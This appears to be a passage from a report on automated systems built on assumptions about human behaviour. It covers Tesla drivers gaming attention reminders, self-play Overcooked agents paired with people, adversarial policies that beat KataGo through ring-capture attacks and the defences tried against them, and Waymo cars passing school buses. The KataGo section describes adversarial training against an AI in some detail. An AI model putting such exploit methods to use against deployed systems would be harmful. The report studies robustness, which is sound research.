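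Teslas were also still hitting emergency vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove through the cones and flares on a closed freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. If the car's data confirm this, the question will be why the monitoring did not detect that he was asleep. So far, his statement is the main evidence.

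*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three partly redacted federal filings about fatal crashes. A record that a system was engaged does not show whether it caused the crash or what the driver was doing, and the redactions make it harder for outsiders to find out.

### Drivers who learn the reminder

Most of the fixes in aviation and medicine changed a machine or an instruction, and their designers could expect people to behave much as they had before. Attention reminders, by contrast, are meant to change behaviour, and drivers may learn to do what stops the reminders without watching the road any more than they did.

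Suppose that, before a car has any reminders, 60 out of 100 drivers keep a hand on the wheel, and 54 of those 60 (90%) are watching the road. A hand on the wheel then looks like good evidence of attention. The maker adds a reminder, and 95 drivers now keep a hand on the wheel. If only 10 of the 35 newcomers are watching, then 64 of the 95 are watching, or 67%. The reminder may have made some drivers more attentive, but it has also made the sensor a worse guide to which drivers are attentive. The maker could not have learned this from data collected before the reminder existed.

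The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, observed something similar in two studies it published in 2024. In one, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect it.

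The drivers soon learned to respond before a warning escalated. Some learned the interval between reminders and did other things in between, nudging the wheel when a reminder was due. Fewer warnings reached the more urgent stages, so by the car's measure the drivers had improved. But an observer watching their eyes and hands would have seen them getting better at fitting other activities into the drive.

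In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo with a comparable system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. They were more likely to use a phone, eat or do other distracting things when the system was on than when they drove without it, and for many the tendency grew with experience.

Both samples were small. Because every driver in the Tesla study received the reminders, the results can't separate adaptation to the reminders from growing trust in the steering, which would also tempt people to look away. Either way, a trial lasting an afternoon would have missed the change because it would have recorded only drivers who were still new to the system.

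The data that NHTSA requested from Tesla in May 2024 could help to show how much this happens across a whole fleet. The regulator asked for the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and the number of warnings and suspensions. If warnings and crashes per mile both fell, drivers were probably paying more attention, but if only warnings fell, they had probably learned how to avoid them.

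### The case for stronger monitoring

Monitoring can still be useful. The IIHS researchers concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that it is difficult to turn that change into attention. This is the best direct evidence for reminders, and it suggests that carmakers should improve how they measure attention. If a camera tracks their eyes, drivers can less easily pass the check by nudging the wheel, and they would find it harder to plan around reminders that come at irregular intervals.

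Monitoring drivers could also have a large benefit. In more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could time, the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard. Monitoring that made even some of these drivers look up would have prevented collisions or made them less severe.

NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers and called it an "industry outlier" for pairing a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that drivers could use very freely. In the other cars the agency tested, assistance resumed after the driver steered briefly, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched Autosteer off. Design choices like these could plausibly affect drivers' attention. But the comparison does not establish that the other makers' cars crash less, because most of those companies learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims. For this reason, NHTSA relied on the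 circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple comparison of crash rates.

Tesla's argument about the three FSD crashes implies a different remedy, improving the software so that it leaves fewer mistakes for the driver to catch. Better software does prevent crashes that no reminder would have prevented. But as long as the driver remains the backup, better automation also makes watching harder, which is Bainbridge's irony.

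Drivers may find it harder to adapt to consequences outside the car than to a chime. Each time an operator looked away, Uber's supervisors received a report and could check the video. Tesla's one-week suspension has some of the same effect, but it depends on the car's own warnings, so a driver who has learned to keep the sensor from triggering them will never be suspended.

Designers can also ask less of the driver. Automatic emergency braking works in the last second or two whether or not anyone is watching. Uber accepted this when it turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on. A maker can also restrict a system to roads where it can handle most hazards. NHTSA had raised concerns about drivers using Autopilot away from highways, but after the recall they could still do so, under stricter demands on their attention.

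## Game-playing programs trained with copies of themselves

Self-play, or training a program with copies of itself, needs no records of human games and has produced programs that beat the best human Go players. But these programs depend on an unwritten assumption that other players will act as they do. Ordinary people broke this assumption as soon as they played a cooperative cooking game with such programs. In Go, researchers had to search for a way to exploit it, and they found one about three years after the program they attacked became public.

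### What self-play optimises

Self-play looks for the program that gets the highest average score when its partner is a copy of itself. A program meant to play with people should instead have the highest score averaged over the people it will meet.

These goals can favour different programs. Suppose two cooks share a narrow, ring-shaped corridor and get in each other's way unless both go round in the same direction. A pair scores 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise, and half of all people prefer each direction.

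| Program | With a copy of itself | With a clockwise person | With an anticlockwise person | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes clockwise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always goes anticlockwise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follows its partner's direction | Close to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, a program that follows its partner scores no higher than one that doesn't, and may score slightly lower, because two copies can keep switching direction to match each other. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why training does not correct this. Once two cooperating copies have settled on a convention, neither gains by trying another one alone, so they stop producing new experience. Copies in a competitive game keep producing new situations because each gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses.

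Wrongly predicting another player's move does more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program plans for its opponent's best reply, which would leave the program with 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst result in the tree.

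The designers of ACAS X had to write down how quickly pilots respond, whereas a program trained by self-play has only its own neural network as a model of the other player. Programs trained this way can develop conventions that are very hard to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

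### Overcooked with a human partner

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked to test this. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a different job that they can do faster.
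- *Coordination Ring* makes both cooks travel round a narrow loop.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks, so neither can serve a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

The researchers trained one program with copies of itself and another in a population of programs that played with each other. They also wrote a planner that computed a nearly optimal joint plan and updated it after every step. For comparison, they collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the human moves. They then trained another program to cook with this imitation as its partner. In tests, a second imitation, based on separate games, stood in for a person.

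The self-play and population programs scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the simulated person. Some drop was inevitable because the simulated person was a weaker cook, but a program trained with that exact partner did much better, so most of the lost points could have been earned. The problem is not specific to neural networks. The planner showed the same pattern, largely because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, and the simulated person was much slower.

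The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of three programs. The program trained with the imitation of human players scored higher than the self-play and population programs in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those programs in the other two kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

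Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play program kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Like the anaesthetic staff who invented a set-up routine for their new monitors, these players made up for a design fault, so the fault was only partly visible in the score. Adapting did not always work. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play program used only the top pot, so it waited for soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one.

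### Other partners in training

Training with imitations of people is what this report calls a new model of behaviour, and its results depend on how accurate the imitation is. In the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, the imitation was poor and the advantage over self-play mostly disappeared. A planner that relied on an inaccurate imitation got stuck in loops and could do much worse than one with the right model.

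Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play. They start from different random numbers, so they settle on different conventions. Save each one at the start, halfway and at the end of its training, to represent a beginner, an average player and an expert.
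2. Freeze all of these and train a new program with partners drawn from the pool. The partners cannot adapt, so the new program has to.

The DeepMind researchers also tested a version that used only the experts. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Test partner | Pool with beginners and average players | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
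| Unfamiliar self-play programs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained programs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill was important. Training with thirty-two experts who had different conventions prepared a program poorly for a partner who was slow or made mistakes. The last row makes the full method look somewhat better than it is, because its pool included untrained programs, though not the ones in the test.

In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and the Fictitious Co-Play program delivered more soups than teams of a person and a program trained by self-play, in a population, or with imitations of humans. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play program as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people do, while the other programs strongly favoured one.

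Training with a pool of partners still assumes that people want to earn as many points as possible, because every program in the pool was trained to do so. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so every partner in the pool cooks onions. When a person who dislikes onions collects tomatoes instead, the Fictitious Co-Play program spoils their soup. The remedy is to add partners with other preferences, but somebody has to think of those preferences. Strouse and colleagues had acknowledged that Fictitious Co-Play needs a known, fixed reward and does not infer what a person wants.

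### Tests for unusual partners

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, argued that average scores are a poor guide to how programs handle rare situations. They had first tried pairing their programs with human players, but the results varied so much that they would have needed enormous samples. They instead used unit tests, a method from software engineering in which a programmer writes down an awkward case and the correct response to it.

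Some of the tests put the kitchen in an odd state, for example with too many objects on the counters. Others gave the program an odd partner, such as one who blocked the dish dispenser or kept trying to walk through the program's position. The hardest tests required the program to remember what its partner had been doing. In these, the partner might stand still, as if away from the keyboard, or act at random, and the program had to do both jobs.

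None of the trained programs scored above 65%. The tests were not unreasonably hard, because a planner with hand-written rules for reasoning about its partner scored 86% on odd kitchens, 95% on odd partners and 75% on the memory tests. (The trained programs predate Fictitious Co-Play, so these scores say nothing about that method.)

The test scores and the average game score often gave conflicting results. When Knott and colleagues started training games from positions that had come up in games between human players, the programs passed more tests, but their average score stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the change. Training with a group of imitations of human players improved both measures, whereas training with a group of hand-designed partners mostly had no effect or made things worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that the hand-designed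 partners were too varied for the program to learn from.

Tests like these cover only the deviations their designers can imagine. Knott and colleagues reduced the problem by playing against their own programs in deliberately strange ways and turning what they found into new tests. They still warned that a perfect score would not prove a program reliable.

### New partners in new kitchens

All these programs learned one kitchen at a time. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single program on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating and make self-play viable after all. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025. They wrote software that could generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, trained one program by self-play on kitchens the software generated, and kept the five original kitchens for testing.

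Training in new kitchens helps the program work with new partners, even though its only training partner is still a copy of itself. Jha and colleagues' explanation is that a habit such as "go to the third square from the left" stops working when the kitchen changes, so the program has to learn something more general, such as cooking the onions and keeping out of the other cook's way.

Fictitious Co-Play scored zero every time on 100 new kitchens. So did E3T, a leading single-kitchen method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. The comparison is rather harsh, since neither program was designed to change kitchens. But a household robot would not be very useful if it needed retraining whenever someone moved a table.

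Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The program trained across kitchens had never seen either layout. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, both of which had trained on those layouts. People still rated it a better partner than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Extra training on a single kitchen raised its score with unfamiliar programs in that kitchen but made it worse in new ones.

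Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained several self-play programs across many kitchens and saved a copy of each at three stages of training. They then trained a new program with these copies as partners, again across many kitchens. The new program also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's actions.

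They first tried a simpler game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. A program trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as the combined method with new partners and new goal positions, so self-play across layouts had still produced private conventions. In Overcooked, 73 people played in the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. The combined method scored higher than all five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play and the 2025 program, and people found it the most adaptable partner.

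This is the best evidence so far that the gains extend to new partners and new kitchens together, but it is limited. The combined method was not compared with E3T, the highest scorer from 2025, so it is unclear whether it would beat it. The two studies also come from overlapping teams at the University of Washington. More varied partners alone do not explain the success, since by the researchers' own measure the combined method's pool was about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and less varied than that of another method it beat. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also reports gains with a simulated person on five unseen kitchens, after training on 6,000 generated ones.

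Overcooked may be too easy a test of how well programs coordinate with new partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, expanded training to include positions that a program might encounter with an unknown partner, and concluded that the original game is not a suitable benchmark for this kind of coordination. If unfamiliar positions cause much of the trouble, a higher score may show only that a program handles odd positions, not that it adapts to its partner. Their new version hides some information from each player and adds chance, so partners may have to work out how to signal to each other during play. Zhang and colleagues name this version as a next step.

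### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

Self-play corrects only the mistakes that a copy of the program would exploit. In theory, this is enough in a game like Go, because if the copies reached perfect play, no opponent could do better against the program than a copy does. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program plays perfectly.

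KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network estimates the best next move and the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead, and the number of *visits* is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it was much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had an accurate model of its opponent. KataGo's search predicted the adversary's moves as if the adversary played like KataGo.

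The first adversary claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were won. The adversary passed too and won on a technicality, because the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory with enemy stones in it. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

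The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbade it to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. So they trained a new adversary against it, and this one found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

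| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows cover the version with the passing rule, and the last two cover the original. More search helped, but at 10 million visits KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

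Human amateurs easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned its method without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs the same way.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the existing adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

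Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings.

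| Defence | Against the original or earlier adversaries | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions | Original adversary wins no games | 91% at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096 (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Earlier adversaries win a few percent | 81% at 512 visits; another wins 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

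Nearly all the new adversaries captured rings of stones, though the rings differed in size and in what was inside them. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the variants about equally well. The 91% result came from a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But it had needed less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat. These figures are for the programs as of May 2024.

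The transformer result is evidence against the convolutional network being the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions it misjudges. However, they cannot rule out a more general weakness of neural networks, and one result supports that possibility. By 2024, KataGo had trained on many ring positions but still misjudged new ones, so a lack of unfamiliar opponents can't be the whole explanation.

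### A known attack and a fresh search

Let W(v, a) be the share of games that adversary a wins against program v. Resistance to a known attack means that W(v, a₀) is low for one particular adversary a₀. To measure resistance to a fresh search, let A(B) be all the adversaries that someone could find with a computing budget B while training against v. The relevant number is then

maximum of W(v, a) over all a in A(B)

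Defending against an existing adversary is easier than defending against one trained later. A developer who already has the adversary a₀ can train the program v to beat it. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But an attacker who trains after the defence is finished can look for attacks it doesn't cover. A claim that a program is secure therefore needs to state how much computing the attacker could use, for example "no adversary found using a tenth of the program's own training compute wins more than 1% of games".

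Most safety tests of the systems described so far measure how well a system resists a known deviation. Canada's certification scenario for go-arounds, for example, did not include a bounce like the one at Copenhagen. Similarly, KataGo's training did not include every shape of ring.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that developers can train against many more of them. They also suggest replacing simple self-play with methods that maintain a varied set of opponents, or letting the program keep learning after release. Continued learning would deny attackers the advantage of training against a fixed target, but it would be a drawback in an aircraft or a medical device, where a regulator approves one particular version.

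### Accidents and attacks

The Go results measure how badly a program can do against an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses. Most of the people in this report were instead trying to land an aircraft, treat a patient or drive home. Their risk of accidents is the expected harm from each behaviour, weighted by its probability and added up over all behaviours. An attacker can pick the most harmful behaviour, however rarely it happens by chance. A behaviour that always causes a failure but happens by chance once in a billion uses therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of accidents, but an attacker could use it every time.

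KataGo appears to be a case of this kind. People had used it for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Players probably exploited them by accident very rarely, though nobody had counted, and a player who captured a ring by luck might not have realised why it worked. In Overcooked, by contrast, using both pots is ordinary play, so the self-play program failed with partners who were not trying to make it fail.

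A learned controller that works alongside people is therefore more like an Overcooked-playing program than a Go-playing one. Its developers should look first for common human behaviour that is missing from its training, and a trial with a few dozen people can reveal much of it. The 72% and 91% win rates do not estimate how often such a controller would fail in normal use.

The distinction is less clear when people adapt. Drivers who nudge the wheel to silence an attention reminder are looking for behaviour that satisfies the sensor, even though they are not trying to crash, and they will find new tricks if the maker blocks the old one. The Go expert's success also shows that people can learn an attack that a computer discovered. Stopped school buses, however, do not change in response to a driverless car's new software. An update that handles the known cases therefore has a better chance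 of lasting, provided it covers the ordinary variety of buses and roads.

Developers can also use an adversary to look for accidents. The ring adversary used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it exposed a weakness that three years of public use had not. In cooperative tasks, though, the adversary needs limits. Knott and colleagues point out that a hostile partner in Overcooked can stand in front of the serving counter, which no program can overcome. Similarly, a simulated pedestrian with no restrictions can step out a metre in front of a moving car. To learn something useful, the developer has to restrict the adversary to what people might plausibly do. That restriction is another assumption about behaviour, but one that has to be written down.

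Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A physical controller can also have a separate check that does not depend on the network's judgement, which KataGo mostly lacked. The rule against passing was one such check. It tested whether a pass could change the result, regardless of what the opponent had done, and the researchers confirmed that the ring adversary never won by inducing an early pass. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, but it was possible only because someone could define a harmful pass exactly, and nobody had an equally simple definition of a ring in danger.

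## Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its driving system is at least partly a learned controller. In the school year that began in August 2025, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 24 times, and they continued to do so after Waymo sent every car a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo says that none of the cars hit anyone. According to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses, and almost half of those killed were pedestrians under 18.

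### Stopping and moving again

A US school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, according to the local news outlet Community Impact, drivers on both sides of the road must then stop, unless the bus is on the opposite side of a divided highway. They must stay stopped while the bus is signalling. Waymo's explanation of the fault concerns the decision about when to move again.

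In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars try not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus would drive on if its software determined that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature already existed, but it began to cause trouble with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September.

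Let B mean that the software believes the bus is signalling, and I that it believes the car is in the way. The recall report then implies roughly these rules, though Waymo's real code is certainly more complicated:

- Before the update: drive on if B is false or I is true.
- After the update: drive on only if B is false.

Under the second rule, a wrong prediction about what the bus will do no longer makes the car move while the bus is signalling, so the update looks like a structural fix for that mistake. But a car can still pass the bus if it wrongly registers the lights as off, or if it never stops.

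It is unclear whether a behavioural assumption was at fault. Waymo has not said what its new method predicted buses would do, how much of the method came from training, or why it led the software to classify the cars as blocking the buses. The software may have wrongly predicted that a stopped bus was about to pull out, or it may have predicted the bus's movement correctly and misjudged how much room the bus needed. Either way, the bus drivers were following the law, so any departure from the software's predictions was ordinary behaviour.

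NHTSA asked for many of the missing details in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including how a car or a remote worker decides that the car may proceed, and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that the problem looks like the result of a move towards *end-to-end learning*, in which one trained model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Older designs have separate modules for detecting objects and applying explicit rules. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two. The change in prediction that Waymo reported fits her explanation, but it could also have happened inside a single module of an older design.

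### From Atlanta to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates its cars in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
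| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the update was adequate |

The Atlanta car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably already happened, since Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week.

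Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in cases of the company's cars passing stopped school buses. Like Tesla's Autopilot remedy, the fix was a software update, and because Waymo owns its cars, it could update all of them in under two weeks. The December recall formally recorded an update the cars already had, so it didn't change how they drove.

On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo told the Austin district in a letter that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations it had counted had happened since that letter. In one, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. These five violations are weak evidence against the update, because some of the cars may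 still have been running the old software.

A better reason for doubt is that Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of them either had another cause or had not yet been identified by Waymo as cases of this fault. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that the cars treat a bus like a stop sign and that some don't stop at all. The fault Waymo described could explain why cars stop and then drive on, but not why some never stop.

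### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented violation after the update happened just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. An empty Waymo car came towards a school bus on an undivided road in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

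The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the meantime. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The November update may have worked as intended here, since the car waited for an answer instead of moving off to clear the way. The error was in B, the belief about whether the bus was signalling, which the system let a person settle. Whatever was wrong with the earlier software, this arrangement does make a behavioural assumption, that the remote worker will answer correctly. It is also a good example of Bainbridge's leftover tasks, because the worker gets the question that the software could not answer and has to answer it from another state.

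The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how much time they had, or whether the car's sensors had detected the stop arms. If the sensors had detected them, a simple interlock could have kept the car still until the arms folded back, regardless of the agent's answer. Otherwise, the agent was the only protection left. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February that remote workers, often overseas, help the cars in unusual situations, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

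Waymo had already been working on how its cars recognise a signalling bus. In early December the district lent it a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Hafezizadeh complained that two or three more violations followed. Engineers need time to turn recordings into tested software, so those violations don't show that the exercise was useless. Testing in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises the lights, but it probably shows very little about what the car does when other drivers are passing the bus or when a remote worker makes a mistake.

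A violation on 19 December looks different from the others. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video in which a car slowed but never fully stopped while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. So cars were passing buses in at least three ways: by moving off to clear the road, by acting on a wrong answer and by not stopping. Waymo says the November release contained other improvements around school buses, but it has explained only how it dealt with the first of these problems.

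### Counting the violations

Published counts of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin range from 19 to 24, mostly because they come from different dates. The district had counted 19 by 20 November and recorded a 20th on 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brings the total to the 24 that the district reported in mid-January.

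Other counts differ. The Independent reported at least 22 after the 19 December event, with children visible in seven of the videos. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gave 23 in late January, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The NTSB mentions another violation on 14 January, which the district may not have included in its 24. The Verge dates one to 19 January, but this may be wrong because schools normally close that day for Martin Luther King Jr. Day. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations by one count, while Blad reported nine since May 2025.

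Austin is also unusually good at catching vehicles that pass stopped school buses. Since 2024, all 519 of the school district's buses have had cameras that record these vehicles, and the police review the footage before issuing a citation. Waymo's cars may well be passing stopped buses elsewhere without being recorded.

### The rate before and after the update

In its letter of 20 November, the district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week for the first 19. It had counted five more by 14 January, just under eight weeks later, or about 0.6 a week. By this rough comparison, the rate fell by almost 60%.

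But school buses don't run during the holidays. If schools were closed for three of those eight weeks, for Thanksgiving and Christmas, the five violations happened in about five school weeks, or about one a week, and the rate fell by only about a third.

A fall of that size could easily be luck. If the update had made no difference, each of the 24 violations would have had a 5 in 17.7 chance (28%) of landing in the later period. On average, about seven would land there, and five or fewer would do so 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a fall of 80% to a rise of 85%.

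The comparison also assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses equally often in both periods, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The table starts from the fall of a third and shows how much a difference in the number of encounters would matter.

| Encounters with stopped buses per school week, after the update | Change in violations per encounter |
|---|---|
| Half as many | Up by about a third |
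| The same | Down by about a third |
| Half as many again | Down by about 55% |

Suppose instead that the update completely fixed the fault Waymo had found, that all 12 linked citations were in Austin, and that the other seven violations had different causes. Those seven occurred at a rate of about 0.55 a week, so we would expect roughly three in the next five school weeks. Five or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The Austin figures are therefore compatible with an update that fixed the fault completely or one that did nothing.

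Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that in early December Waymo already believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. The update had been out for less than three weeks, one of which was probably a school holiday. Two school weeks without a violation would have been very little evidence, since at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week that would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Waymo may have relied on simulations or on encounters in other cities, but it has not published that evidence.

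### The federal inquiries in late 2026

NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. By NHTSA's count, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update.

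The majority after the update doesn't by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was also much longer. If the count runs from August 2025 to October 2026, it covers about 13 school weeks before the update and 35 after it. With no change in the rate, 73% of the incidents would have come afterwards. Even an update that cut the rate by 60% would leave slightly more incidents after it than before, about 14 compared with 13. If the count ended earlier in 2026, the majority would be stronger evidence against the update.

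The numbers are confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that NHTSA blacked out the total and listed eight citations from Austin. These may be the citations since the update, because press and official accounts date six or seven violations to that period, but this is a guess. Since most of Austin's known violations came before the update, NHTSA must have counted many incidents that happened in other cities or never led to a citation. Its definition of an incident is broad and includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm.

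In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If this is accurate, it is much better evidence of improvement than anything from the previous winter. April to early November contains roughly 20 school weeks, so at one violation a week, Austin alone would have produced about 20. Even at a fifth of that rate, the chance of none would be only about 2%.

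So something probably changed, either in the software or in where and when the cars drive. Peña told senators in February that Waymo was developing fixes for each incident and had already installed some, but the company has not described them. If these fixes caused the improvement, the case supports repeated patching more than the first update alone would suggest.

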